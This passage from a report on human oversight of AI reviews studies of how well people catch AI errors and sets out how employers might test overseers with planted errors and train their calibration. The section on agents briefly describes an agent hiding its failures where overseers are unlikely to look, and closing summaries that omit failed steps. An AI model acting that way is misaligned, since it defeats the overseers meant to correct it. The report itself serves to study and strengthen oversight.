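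The confidence ratings, which people gave before and after each piece of advice, are more worrying. On the LSAT problems, confidence rose more when people had made the wrong decision about the advice than when they had made the right one. The reminder group was a partial exception, because they gained less confidence from following wrong advice than from following right advice. So the one-sentence reminder may have improved both discernment and resolution in this one task. But Bo and colleagues don't report whether average confidence in individual answers differed between the versions. In a rating at the end, only the people who had seen highlighted words said the advice had made them significantly less confident than ordinary advice did.

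### Judging work that is hard to judge alone

A careful pupil can check the answer to a maths puzzle, but people overseeing AI may have to judge work they could not have done themselves. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways to help people judge such work reliably, often with help from AI. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested simple methods in two studies, using questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine or surgery, and Lojban, an invented language. One question gave two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" that differed by a single word.

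In the first study, 192 people answered four two-option questions alone, discussed each with GPT-3.5, and answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model was right on three of the four when asked directly, and they told participants that it was usually but not always right. Everyone also got a tutorial on questioning the model, for example by asking for its detailed reasoning or presenting each option separately to look for contradictions. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both options.

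People answered 55% of the questions correctly on their own and 71% after the conversation, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by copying the model's direct answers. The model got one of each person's questions wrong, and 72 of the 192 people (37.5%) ended up with the right answer to that question. This implies that they answered about 82% of the questions correctly when the model was right. By the formula in the previous section, people with these rates would score higher than a model only if it is right less than about 68% of the time.

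Even the 37.5% figure overstates how well participants could catch errors. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model changed its answer during the conversation and argued for the correct one. In 40, people found contradictions in what it said, worked out the right answer from its replies, or both. The rest included slips and lucky guesses. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that was wrong but consistent, or skilled at deceiving.

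Reading both arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy, which was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them. People who read them did better on the questions the model had wrong. But they also moved less towards the model's answers in general, with no clear sign that they distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. This could be another case of greater suspicion, although their accuracy on the other questions did not obviously suffer. Their stated probabilities were slightly less accurate (by Brier score), because the model was usually right and they were less confident in its answers.

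The second study gave people more time and better sources. The researchers hired 106 British freelancers, who worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer with its reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online without other AI tools. Half also got AI-written research questions meant to help them check the answer. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time.

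Freelancers with the research questions were right 73% of the time and those without them 74%. Experts who reviewed the lists thought only about 40% of the questions would have led a non-expert in a useful direction, so the experiment did not test good guidance. A separate group of ten people, who did the research without seeing the AI's answer, also averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 among the freelancers who saw only the AI's answer. Two of the ten did better than all 106 freelancers, and two did worse than nearly all of them. Seeing the AI's answer seems to have moved people's scores towards the AI's own, which protected the weakest and may have held back the strongest, though ten people are too few to be sure.

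After 20 minutes of research, freelancers were on average more confident in the AI's answer than before, even when it was wrong. The researchers offered later participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer, but this didn't prevent the increase. Confidence rose more when the AI was right, so the research helped somewhat. But an overseer who feels surer of a wrong answer after checking it is less likely to ask someone else to look.

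Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains several true statements, and each one a person verifies can seem to support the conclusion. That explanation is plausible, but the study didn't isolate it, because no randomised group researched the same questions before seeing the AI's answer. Unbiased people might also become surer of a wrong answer if they found misleading or overly technical sources, which is likely with questions chosen for their difficulty.

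Both studies looked for an effect that Bowman and colleagues had found earlier, in which people working with a model did better than the model alone or people alone. When Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data from that earlier experiment, they found that people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to answer factual questions correctly. They suggest that much of the advantage came from people simply answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't. This strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't, so it becomes less useful as models improve.

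### Experts and planted errors

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked twelve experts, all with teaching experience, to check the scores of an AI system of the same name. The system scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The experts first scored 12 videos without help. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated their agreement with each from 1 to 5, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They told the experts to "verify, don't copy" but did not mention the alterations.

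After removing unsuitable cases, the researchers had 26 planted errors to compare with 80 scores that the AI had roughly right. They counted an agreement rating of 1 or 2 as catching an error.

| | Share rated 1 or 2 |
|---|---|
| All planted errors | 44% |
| Scores made too high | 51% |
| Scores made too low | 40% |
| Scores altered by 2 points | 29% |
| Scores altered by 3 points | 41% |
| Scores altered by 4 points | 55% |
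| Correct AI scores (false alarms) | 10% |

The hit rate of 44% and false alarm rate of 10% give a d′ of 1.13 and a c of 0.72. The experts could tell wrong scores from right ones reasonably well but were reluctant to object. They accepted 45% of even the scores altered by four points, a change that turns the lowest possible score into the highest or the reverse.

Dong and colleagues also report an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.77, which means that a randomly chosen planted error got less agreement than a randomly chosen correct score about 77% of the time. The AUC is higher than the catch rate because it uses the whole scale, so an employer who read 0.77 as the share of errors caught would greatly overestimate how many the experts caught. For example, an expert who gives a planted error a 3 and a correct score a 4 has ranked them correctly, which raises the AUC, but has not caught the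 error, because a 3 does not flag it as wrong.

The 44% applies only to errors that someone could verify from the video, because Dong and colleagues excluded planted errors that required outside knowledge. Such errors can be much harder to find. One video on cell division placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they watched alone, but EduPanel pointed out the error.

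Experts revised only 21% of their own ratings where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a problem without acting on it. But these experts had already given their own scores, so keeping them was usually the right response to a planted error. Of their revisions on those items, 17% moved towards the planted score and away from the reference, or about 11 of 312 ratings.

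The study's design may explain much of that low figure. An overseer who sees the AI's output first has no independent score to fall back on, and accepts the error by doing nothing. There, the 56% of planted errors that these experts failed to flag could all be accepted. On the unaltered scores, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 points to 0.73 after they saw the AI's assessments. Practice may explain part of that improvement, since no group scored the videos twice without the AI.

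The study had no training arm, so it doesn't show whether preparation would have raised the 44%. The experts also weren't asked how sure they were of their own judgments. Their agreement ratings don't show this, because an expert can agree with the AI's score firmly or with many doubts.

### The studies on the grid

This table places each study on the grid of outcomes by its best estimate, and several entries could change with a larger sample.

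| Study | Preparation | Discernment | Confidence | Place on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | Four-minute lesson | Flat or down | Flat for individual answers | No change in either, or worse without feeling it |
| Clerc and colleagues | Two-hour workshop | Flat or up | Collected, but no comparison reported | Row unknown |
| He and colleagues | Debugging practice | Flat | Measured only in combination with accuracy | Row unknown |
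| Peters and Scharlau | Instruction to be sceptical | Flat | Collected, but not analysed | Row unknown |
| Bo and colleagues | Reminder to verify | Up on LSAT problems, flat on jars | No comparison of individual answers reported | Row unknown |
| Bo and colleagues | Highlighted words | Flat | Down in a rating at the end | More doubtful only |
| Recchia and colleagues, first study | Arguments for both options | Flat overall | Down for the AI's answer | More doubtful only |
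| Recchia and colleagues, second study | Research questions | Flat | Flat when the AI was wrong, slightly lower when it was right | No change in either, or more doubtful only |
| Dong and colleagues | None compared | No comparison | **Never measured** | Can't be placed |

None of these experiments found that preparation raised confidence without improving detection. Where researchers compared confidence between groups, preparation left it unchanged or lowered it, perhaps because most of these lessons and warnings told people that the AI makes mistakes. Courses on spotting lies or deepfakes also tell people that they are learning to catch them, which may raise confidence more.

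Three studies in this section found that people felt surer in some way when overseeing AI, or doing something close to it, but none found that training made people more confident in their judgments. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers grew more confident in wrong answers as they did their own research, with or without the research questions. Bo and colleagues' participants gained more confidence from bad decisions about advice than from good ones. Puppart and Aru's pupils felt better informed but didn't trust their own answers more.

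### How much of the case is direct

There is fairly good direct evidence that people miss many AI errors even when they know errors are possible. The pupils in Estonia accepted about half of the wrong answers, the experts failed to flag more than half of the planted errors, and most of Recchia and colleagues' first group agreed with the model on the question it got wrong. There is also weaker direct evidence that brief warnings and lessons often make people reject more advice, whether correct or incorrect, though the workshop and the reminder to verify may be exceptions.

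The claim that training could leave overseers more confident but no better at catching errors is mostly an inference. Its strongest support is Kassin and Fong's small experiment on lie detection. The deepfake studies add only a little support. Bray and colleagues' results with one-time advice fit the claim, but in other deepfake experiments confidence rose along with skill or fell as accuracy improved. The two large phishing trials from 2025 don't report employees' confidence, so they can't be used to test the claim.

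The inference from fake faces to AI errors could be too pessimistic. A face offers only a few visual flaws to look for, but an overseer can often rerun a calculation, open a cited source or ask the AI to explain a step. Teaching people to do those things may produce more real skill than teaching them a list of tell-tale signs. The inference could also be too optimistic, because a wrong AI answer comes with reasons and a fake face doesn't. The freelancers' research shows how checking some of those reasons can add misplaced confidence.

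The participants were also in a very different position from typical overseers, as they were pupils, online workers, freelancers and a dozen teachers. No study compared trained and untrained staff whose job was to oversee an AI system. The longest preparation lasted two hours. Most of the AI answers came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and people who learned to catch obvious errors, such as a weight of minus 200 grams, may be poorly prepared for the subtler mistakes of a stronger model.

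Some of the missing evidence may already exist. Peters and Scharlau told a randomly assigned group of participants to be sceptical, and collected certainty ratings from all participants for every image, with and without advice. Comparing those ratings with accuracy would show whether the instruction changed people's confidence, and whether they were less sure when they followed wrong advice.

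## Measuring whether an overseer can catch errors

No study has compared trained and untrained staff whose job is to oversee an AI system, so an employer that wants to know whether its overseers can catch errors has to test them. Self-ratings and training records are unlikely to be enough. Self-ratings of AI literacy hardly track tested performance, and how recently the San Diego hospital's staff had completed their security course made little difference to how often they clicked on phishing links. The catch rate, which is the share of errors an overseer catches, is a better measure, but an overseer can raise it by rejecting everything.

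Records of ordinary work show how many errors an overseer reported, but not how many there were. An overseer who reported 22 errors last month might have caught 22 out of 23 or 22 out of 200. Planting a known number of errors lets evaluators measure what share the overseer catches.

### Building the test

The tester starts with real outputs from the system the overseer will review and establishes which are correct, which can be hard. In Dong and colleagues' study of AI-scored teaching videos, one researcher set the reference scores and took the AI's comments into account. The experts' own scores, given before they saw the AI's, agreed only moderately (0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). If competent people can't agree whether an output is wrong, the tester should drop it.

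Next, the tester turns some of the correct outputs into errors. The errors should vary in kind and size, because large ones are easier to catch, and the tester should check each one. Dong and colleagues altered 34 of their 120 scores and later discarded eight that failed their checks. They also set aside six unaltered scores that the AI had got wrong by more than a point, because an expert who rightly objected to one of them would have been counted as raising a false alarm.

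The overseer then reviews the mixture with the tools and time limits of the real job, which can be tight. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Without similar time pressure in the test, overseers may catch far more errors than they do on the job.

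For each output, the overseer accepts or flags it and rates how sure they are of that verdict, from 50% to 100%. At the end, they estimate how many of their verdicts were right. The test needs both measures because people judging deepfakes and phishing emails looked overconfident on individual items but not in their estimated totals.

Suppose an overseer named Dana reviews 100 wrong outputs and 100 correct ones. She flags 44 of the wrong ones and 10 of the correct ones. The experts who checked the teaching videos had the same rates, so her d′ (1.13) and c (0.72) match theirs. The table shows her confidence.

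| Confidence | Verdicts | Right | Share right | Errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 26 | 52% | 22 |
| 80% | 80 | 52 | 65% | 23 |
| 95% | 70 | 56 | 80% | 11 |
| **All** | 200 | 134 | 67% | 56 |

Dana's confidence averages 80% and she is right 67% of the time, so she is overconfident by 13 percentage points. If she estimated at the end that she had got 140 verdicts right, she would be only six too high. Her calibration index is 0.018, and her resolution index is 0.012, about a twentieth of the 0.221 she would score if her confidence perfectly separated right verdicts from wrong ones.

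Splitting the results by verdict shows that almost all of Dana's overconfidence in this test is in her acceptances. When she flags an output, she is 82% sure on average and right 81% of the time. When she accepts one, she is 80% sure on average and right only 62% of the time. Overconfidence is worse in acceptances than in flags because nobody rechecks the outputs she accepts.

### How many errors to plant

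A catch rate from a short test is very uncertain. If p is the catch rate and n the number of planted errors, the 95% margin is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With a catch rate of 44% on 20 errors, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.44 × 0.56/20), or about 22 points either way, so the overseer's true rate could be anywhere from 22% to 66%. With 100 errors, the margin falls to about 10 points, and reducing it to 5 points takes about 380 errors.

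The test should include about as many correct outputs as errors. With 20 of each, the margin of error on Dana's d′ of 1.13 is about 0.9, so the test could barely show that she does better than guessing. With 100 of each, it is about 0.4. More of that uncertainty comes from the correct outputs than from the errors, so leaving out correct outputs to save time widens the margin more than leaving out errors would.

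Measuring improvement is harder still, because both scores are uncertain. If a person is tested on 100 errors before a course and 100 different ones after it, the margin of error for the change in their catch rate is about 14 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 44% to 54%, the tester would need about 390 errors in each test. Few employers could ask one person to take tests that long, but they can pool a group's results to find out whether a course works.

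Pooling ratings can make the result look more precise than it is. The 12 experts gave 312 ratings of planted errors, which would put the margin around their 44% at about 6 points if every rating were independent. But there were only 26 different errors. If the experts had all tended to catch the same ones, the margin for errors in general would be closer to 19 points, and adding more reviewers would not narrow it.

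### When errors are rare

Half of the outputs in Dana's test were wrong. Suppose she then reviews 1,000 outputs at work, of which 50 are wrong, and she catches errors and wrongly flags correct outputs at the same rates as in the test.

| | In the test | At work |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs reviewed | 200 | 1,000 |
| Errors among them | 100 | 50 |
| Errors caught | 44 | 22 |
| Errors missed | 56 | 28 |
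| False alarms | 10 | 95 |
| Flags that are right | 81% | 19% |
| Acceptances that are right | 62% | 97% |

She catches 22 errors, misses 28 and raises 95 false alarms, so only about one in five of her flags is correct. Her flags are still useful, because someone who rechecked all 117 flagged outputs would find 22 errors, compared with about six in 117 outputs picked at random.

Her calibration, however, is much worse if she stays about as confident as she was in the test. She is then about 81% sure of flags that are right 19% of the time, and about 82% sure of acceptances that are right 97% of the time. Calibration measured on a test full of errors therefore doesn't hold for work where errors are rare, unless the overseer knows the new error rate and adjusts their confidence.

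The table also assumes that Dana flags outputs as readily at work as in the test, but she probably won't. People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this on radiologists at an American hospital. Over nine months, they added 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, to the normal workload of 14 specialists. They gave the cases fictitious names and records, and added them slowly enough that only about 1% of the mammograms in the workload showed cancer. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the specialists read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where the cancer rate was 50%.

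The specialists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six laboratory readers. False alarms were somewhat less common in the clinic (20% against 27%), though that difference could be due to chance.

The two settings differed in more than rarity. In the laboratory, the specialists knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues reasonably argue that this should have made the specialists less careful there. But knowing that someone will mark their answers can also make people more careful.

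Laboratory experiments that vary only the frequency of targets find the same pattern. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much less ready to report one, with a criterion 1.80 standard deviations higher, but their sensitivity showed no reliable change. The 1.80 is probably an overestimate because smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, but that bias is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

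People's criterion can appear to rise when their attention lapses, even if they haven't decided to be stricter. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) proposes that searchers disengage more often when there is little to find. The mammogram results fit that account well. If the specialists had read four out of five clinic cases exactly as they did in the laboratory, and marked the fifth as healthy without really looking, they would have missed about 30% of the cancers and raised false alarms on about 22% of the healthy cases. Those figures are close to the actual results. Hit and false alarm rates alone can't distinguish a stricter reader from one who sometimes stops paying attention, although an employer would treat the two very differently.

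Whatever the cause, the mammogram rates imply that c was 0.44 higher in the clinic. If rarity raised Dana's c by the same amount and left her d′ unchanged, she would catch 14 of the 50 errors instead of 22 and raise about 40 false alarms instead of 95. The experts' 44% may be higher than they would normally achieve, because more than a quarter of the scores they saw had been altered.

The frequency of each kind of error seems to matter, as well as the overall error rate. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-search game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players also had less chance to learn what the rarest items looked like, so not expecting them may not explain the whole gap. An AI system that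 is wrong 5% of the time may still produce its most dangerous kind of error only once in several thousand outputs.

A classroom test is best read as an upper limit on what an overseer will catch at work. A realistic test must keep errors rare, so it is slow. If Dana reviews 100 outputs a day and one contains a planted error, she needs 100 workdays, or about five months, to see 100 planted errors.

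### Fake threats at airports

Airports already run a slow test of this kind. Threat image projection inserts prerecorded X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the scans of passengers' bags as screeners inspect them. The system records whether the screener spots each fake and gives feedback. Many countries require it. Under European Union rules, many airports send screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate for remedial training, and those screeners must pass a test before they return to work.

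Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, examined the system at one European airport, where screeners caught 88% of the fakes. The researchers asked 51 professional screeners to rate how realistic 600 of the images were. The screeners considered 34% unrealistic, either because the picture looked wrong (a bomb passed through the heel of a shoe, for example) or because they thought no attacker would hide a weapon so badly. They found 65% of the images unrealistic for trays of loose items, compared with 8% for bags.

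Unrealistic fakes are probably easier to spot, so Riz à Porta and colleagues expect the score to overstate how well screeners detect real threats. Live Science's *Mental Bias Puts Airport Security at Risk, and This Tech Could Help* reports that the Transportation Security Administration failed to stop 95% of the dangerous items in a 2015 internal test by the US Department of Homeland Security. The 88% score on fakes comes from a different continent and a different kind of test, so the gap between the two results doesn't measure how much projection overstates screeners' detection of real threats. But the gap is a reason not to rely on the 88% score alone.

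Scores on projected threats seem better suited to comparing screeners. Riz à Porta and colleagues cite evidence that people who score well also do well on a separate certification test. But the score is a hit rate, so a screener can raise it just by stopping more bags. Airports could correct for this by also counting how often each screener stops harmless bags.

Projection is also meant to make threats seem less rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried for the prevalence effect, including slower responses and searching in pairs. The only remedy that helped people find more of the rare targets was bursts of searches in which targets were common and people learned whether they were right. These bursts also raised false alarms. Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger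 to Detect* that newly trained airport screeners found more banned items during such a burst and kept some of the advantage when the items became rare again.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a letter T among Ls and scattered extra targets through the task, much as airports do. In the ordinary version, 10% of the displays contained a T and nobody got feedback. Adding 50 displays that all contained a T, with feedback, helped students find more of the other Ts, and false alarms stayed below about 2%. But the additions raised the share of displays with a T from 10% to 25%, and an employer would have to plant a very large number of errors to match that.

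Feedback on every search can also make people more reluctant to report rare targets than no feedback would, as it did in the experiments that Caruso and colleagues pooled. The likely reason is that nearly all the feedback confirmed that there had been nothing to find. Giving overseers feedback only on planted errors avoids this. Becker and colleagues conclude that planted targets work mainly by making targets seem more common, and not through feedback alone.

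Planting errors may be no better for catching more errors than the simpler precaution of adding a second reader. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. There is still no obvious substitute for planted errors when measuring overseers.

### Where planted errors mislead

The students' results suggest that planting errors at work may help people catch only the kinds of errors that are planted. In a second experiment, Becker and colleagues had people search for either a T or an O and varied which letter they planted. The more often they planted a letter, the better people got at finding it. When they planted only one of the two, people got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often in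 the planted displays, which may explain the result.

Letters on a screen are very different from an AI's legal summary, but the same thing could easily happen to overseers. If the planted errors are mostly wrong numbers, overseers will learn to check numbers. Their scores will rise, but they may miss invented quotations as often as before. To check for this, the tester can hold back some kinds of error and score them separately when they first appear.

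Overseers may also learn to recognise the planted errors by their style. Someone who edits an AI's answer by hand can leave a change of tone, or a conclusion that no longer matches the reasoning. All nine airport screeners whom Riz à Porta and colleagues interviewed said that nothing outside the image, such as a noise or a delay, gave a fake away, but several had noticed badly placed objects. A simple check is to tell a few colleagues that some errors are planted and ask them to tell those apart from the system's own errors. If they can, the test partly measures how well people recognise the tester's edits.

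The difficulty of planted errors is harder to get right. A tester has to know that a planted error is an error, which favours clear-cut mistakes. The teaching-video study, for instance, left out errors that required outside knowledge to find. Evans and colleagues addressed this well by including, among their 50 cancer cases, some mammograms that a radiologist had originally read as normal but in which the tumour was visible in hindsight. An employer can similarly collect errors that its own reviewers missed and that came to light later, though this still leaves out errors that nobody ever discovered.

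A collection of test errors also goes out of date. A new model may stop making the mistakes in last year's test and start making others, so an overseer who scores well on the old test may be prepared only for a system the employer no longer uses. The tester has to collect new errors from each new version and report the score on those separately.

Planting errors in live work requires safeguards. Evans and colleagues blocked their inserted cases from any official reading, and only radiologists who tried to file an abnormal report on one were told it was a test. Similarly, if an overseer approves a planted error in a payment system, someone has to stop the payment.

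### What counts as an item when an agent acts

Everything so far assumes that the overseer judges separate outputs, but AI agents carry out a task as a series of connected steps, with little human direction. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe what an overseer may have to follow: the agent's written reasoning, its plans, the tools it chooses, the instructions it passes to them and the content it produces. All this arrives faster than a person can review it. To calculate rates of hits and false alarms, an evaluator must first decide which parts of this work to count as separate items.

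Treating every action as an item soon becomes unworkable because false alarms accumulate over a run. Suppose an agent takes 200 correct actions and the overseer wrongly flags 1% of actions, a rate that would be excellent for separate documents. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm during the run is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. To interrupt only one correct run in ten, the overseer would have to wrongly flag only about one action in 1,900.

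Treating the whole run as one item avoids that problem, but an overseer could then get credit for flagging a bad run for a mistaken reason. The test could require overseers to point to the step that went wrong, just as the radiologists had to mark where on the image they saw a lesion.

A better unit may be each decision an overseer already has to make. The designs that Mitchell and colleagues recommend include batch review, in which the agent finishes a logical piece of work and shows all its changes together, and action gating, in which it needs explicit verification before a consequential step. Each batch or approval can then be a test item, with one verdict and one confidence rating. The tester should still plant some errors that span more than one item. For example, reading a confidential file in one batch and publishing a report in the next may each be proper, but together they leak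 the file's contents.

An overseer's score should also separate errors caught before they do harm from errors caught afterwards. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines effective oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. An overseer who notices at step 120 that the agent deleted the wrong records at step 40 has found the error but may be too late to prevent the damage.

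Gaube and colleagues also distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, which looks at a system's behaviour over many tasks. Some failures are visible only across many tasks, such as an agent rejecting slightly too many claims from one group of customers. In a test of systemic oversight, each test item might be a month of records. No one could review 100 real months with planted faults, so the tester would need simulated records, and any individual's score would still be rough.

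Testing people who oversee agents also requires different planted errors. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. Useful planted errors would be ones those shortcuts miss, such as an action that departs from the approved plan, faulty code that passes every test, or a closing summary that omits a failed step.

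Mitchell and colleagues suggest that overseers who miss planted errors could be given a break, different duties or retraining. Their position paper doesn't report a trial of this with people overseeing agents. They also warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may work to improve their scores instead of their oversight. Another risk is that an agent that can predict what its overseer is unlikely to inspect could keep its failures there. Planted errors can't easily imitate this, because testers don't place them to avoid inspection.

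### When low confidence is useful

An overseer can refer doubtful verdicts to someone else. Low confidence is useful if it is concentrated on wrong verdicts and the second reviewer has time to check them.

Dana's resolution is poor, but her doubts still help locate errors. In the test, she accepted 40 outputs with only 60% confidence, and 22 of them were errors. At work, with 50 errors in 1,000 outputs, the same pattern would give about 182 doubtful acceptances containing 11 of the 28 errors she misses. That is nearly twice the six or so errors her employer would expect to find by rechecking 182 of her acceptances at random.

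In the second look, a colleague who also catches 44% of errors would find about five of those 11, and possibly fewer, since the errors Dana missed are likely to be hard ones. Whether finding five errors justifies 182 extra checks depends on how much harm an error would do. The checks are probably worthwhile for drug doses, but clearly not for spelling mistakes in a newsletter.

If an overseer were equally unsure of every verdict, that doubt wouldn't help anyone choose what to recheck. An employer should set the threshold for escalation by rank, such as the least certain tenth of an overseer's acceptances, because the same level of confidence means different things for different people.

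Employers can collect a similar signal without asking for a percentage. Dong and colleagues suggest treating experts' disagreement with the AI as a cue for further review. Their experts' average agreement was 2.73 out of 5 on planted errors and 3.85 on correct scores, so even a middling 3 is a warning. Participants in Faas and colleagues' workshops reached a similar idea from experience. Many began by checking every exam answer, found this ineffective and frustrating, and felt better about approaches such as concentrating on borderline cases. The workshops recorded how participants felt about these approaches, but not how many grading errors each one found. Concentrating on borderline cases is also likely to miss errors when the AI and the overseer are both confident, so some of the further reviews should go to confident acceptances picked at random.

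## Designing oversight training and deciding who has passed

An employer that finds its overseers miss half of the planted errors will probably want to train them. There are no studies of working overseers to draw on, so the employer has to borrow ideas from experiments on faces, headlines and puzzles. Some of these ideas have much better support than others.

### What to put in the lessons

Feedback on every judgment has the most experimental support. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, gave 200 people 50 rounds of practice at judging an AI. People watched coloured dots for one second, then saw the AI's claim about which colour had the most dots and how confident the AI was. They judged whether the claim was right and immediately learned the answer. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the AI's stated confidence was the only useful clue. It was a fair guide for one group,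 but for others it was too high, too low or reversed (the AI was usually wrong when it was confident).

| AI's stated confidence | Accuracy, first 10 rounds | Accuracy, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Fair guide | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People in the group with the fair guide got better at telling wrong claims from right ones, not just more suspicious. They rejected 82% of wrong claims, up from 52%, and 10% of right claims, down from 28%. Those rates imply a rise in d′ from about 0.6 to 2.2.

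Every group got feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the task. Familiarity can't explain the gain in the reversed group, because only the feedback could have taught people that a confident AI was usually wrong. But 44% of that group had not learned this by the last 20 rounds.

An overseer's job is much harder than this task, in which people could have used one number to judge correctly, 97% of the time, whether the AI was right. Feedback did little for people judging varied headlines, and practice on hotel reviews didn't improve people's use of an AI's advice. There is therefore strong evidence that feedback teaches people a simple pattern, but weak evidence that it teaches them to find errors in something like a legal summary.

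Moderate evidence supports including correct outputs in the lessons. Lessons on synthetic faces harmed people's ability to recognise real faces less when the lessons also included real faces. Trainees also need to know how often the system errs in normal use. The Delft participants, who practised on advice with unusually many errors, ended up trusting the AI too little.

The main evidence for matching training material to the system is one good experiment with faces, in which lessons about a specific model worked better than a general lesson. Overseers can use such lessons more easily than someone looking at a suspicious profile picture, because they know which system produced the output. Their employer can collect that system's past errors and use them in training.

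Showing trainees the errors they missed seems more likely to make their confidence ratings more accurate than to improve their detection. The learner drivers who discovered their limits on a slippery road drove no better than the others, but they overestimated themselves less. Trainees get the same kind of lesson when they find out they have just approved an invented quotation, but they wouldn't get it from a collection of obvious errors.

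Fairly direct evidence supports retesting overseers after some weeks, since the best deepfake lesson lost most of its advantage within two weeks. Only reasoning supports retesting them after each change of model. An overseer who has learned what to expect from the old model may find those expectations hard to drop, just as many people in Li and Steyvers' reversed group found it hard to drop their initial trust in a confident AI.

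### Training calibration itself

A course can also try to correct people's confidence directly. Ma and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Are You Really Sure?*. Participants used eight facts about a person, such as occupation and years of education, to guess whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the training session, they rated their confidence in each guess from 50% to 100%, then learned the right answer and whether they had been overconfident, underconfident or about right. At the end, they saw a chart showing their accuracy at each confidence level.

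In the main experiment, 57 people had this training and 60 did not. Everyone then judged new cases alone, saw an AI's answer with its confidence, and made a final decision. The trained group's confidence in their first answers matched their accuracy significantly better than the untrained group's did. The trained group's first answers were right 78% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI, and the untrained group did worse than both. Trained people's final decisions were wrong less often than untrained people's when the AI was right, but the difference was not significant when the AI was wrong.

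Catching wrong answers matters most to an overseer, but the experiment tested it on very few cases. In the set-up Ma and colleagues describe, the AI was wrong in five of 20 cases, and it was confident in only one of those five. Trained people also made significantly more errors than untrained people when the AI's confidence was misleading, meaning low on a right answer or high on a wrong one. They had become more likely to side with whoever was more confident, themselves or the AI.

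Practice may explain much of the benefit, because the trained group made extra guesses and learned the answers, while the untrained group only did a few demonstration tasks. Becoming more accurate can improve calibration even if confidence doesn't change. For example, someone who is always 80% sure and goes from 70% to 78% accuracy cuts their overconfidence from 10 percentage points to 2.

An earlier experiment by the same team suggests that practice may not be the full explanation. It compared three methods on 241 people working without AI. The first was the feedback session. The second asked people, before they rated their confidence, which facts pointed against their answer and why they might be wrong. The third had them bet coins on their answers. All three groups were more accurate than a control group, but only the feedback and the questions improved calibration. The questions did so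 without revealing the right answers, though people found them mentally demanding. An employer could cheaply try something similar by asking overseers, before each important approval, where an error would most likely be.

The control group in that experiment was the worst calibrated, but it rated its own confidence as more appropriate than the groups with feedback or questions rated theirs. So an employer shouldn't judge calibration training by asking trainees whether their confidence now seems about right.

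### A trial an employer could run

Suppose a company has 110 people who check an AI system's summaries of contracts. It randomly assigns 55 to the course and 55 to an unrelated lesson of the same length, perhaps on writing clear emails. The control group can take the course after the trial.

Everyone takes a test before the lessons, another within a week afterwards and a third eight weeks later. Each test has the same format and two confidence measures as Dana's, with 40 wrong summaries and 40 correct ones, all new. Both groups take the same tests on the same days, so an unusually hard test affects them equally. The company analyses people in the group it assigned them to, even if they skip the lesson, because excluding them would leave the most diligent trainees and make the course look better than it is.

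The main result compares the groups' change in d′ from the first test to the eight-week test. A gain of 0.3 might be a reasonable target. If overseers start with the teaching-video experts' rates and don't become readier to flag outputs, this gain would raise their hit rate from 44% to 50% and lower their false alarm rate from 10% to 7.6%. In 1,000 outputs, 50 of which contain errors, they would catch three more errors and raise about 23 fewer false alarms. With 55 people in each group, the trial has roughly an 80% chance of detecting such a gain, assuming the benefit varies between people with a standard deviation of about 0.3.

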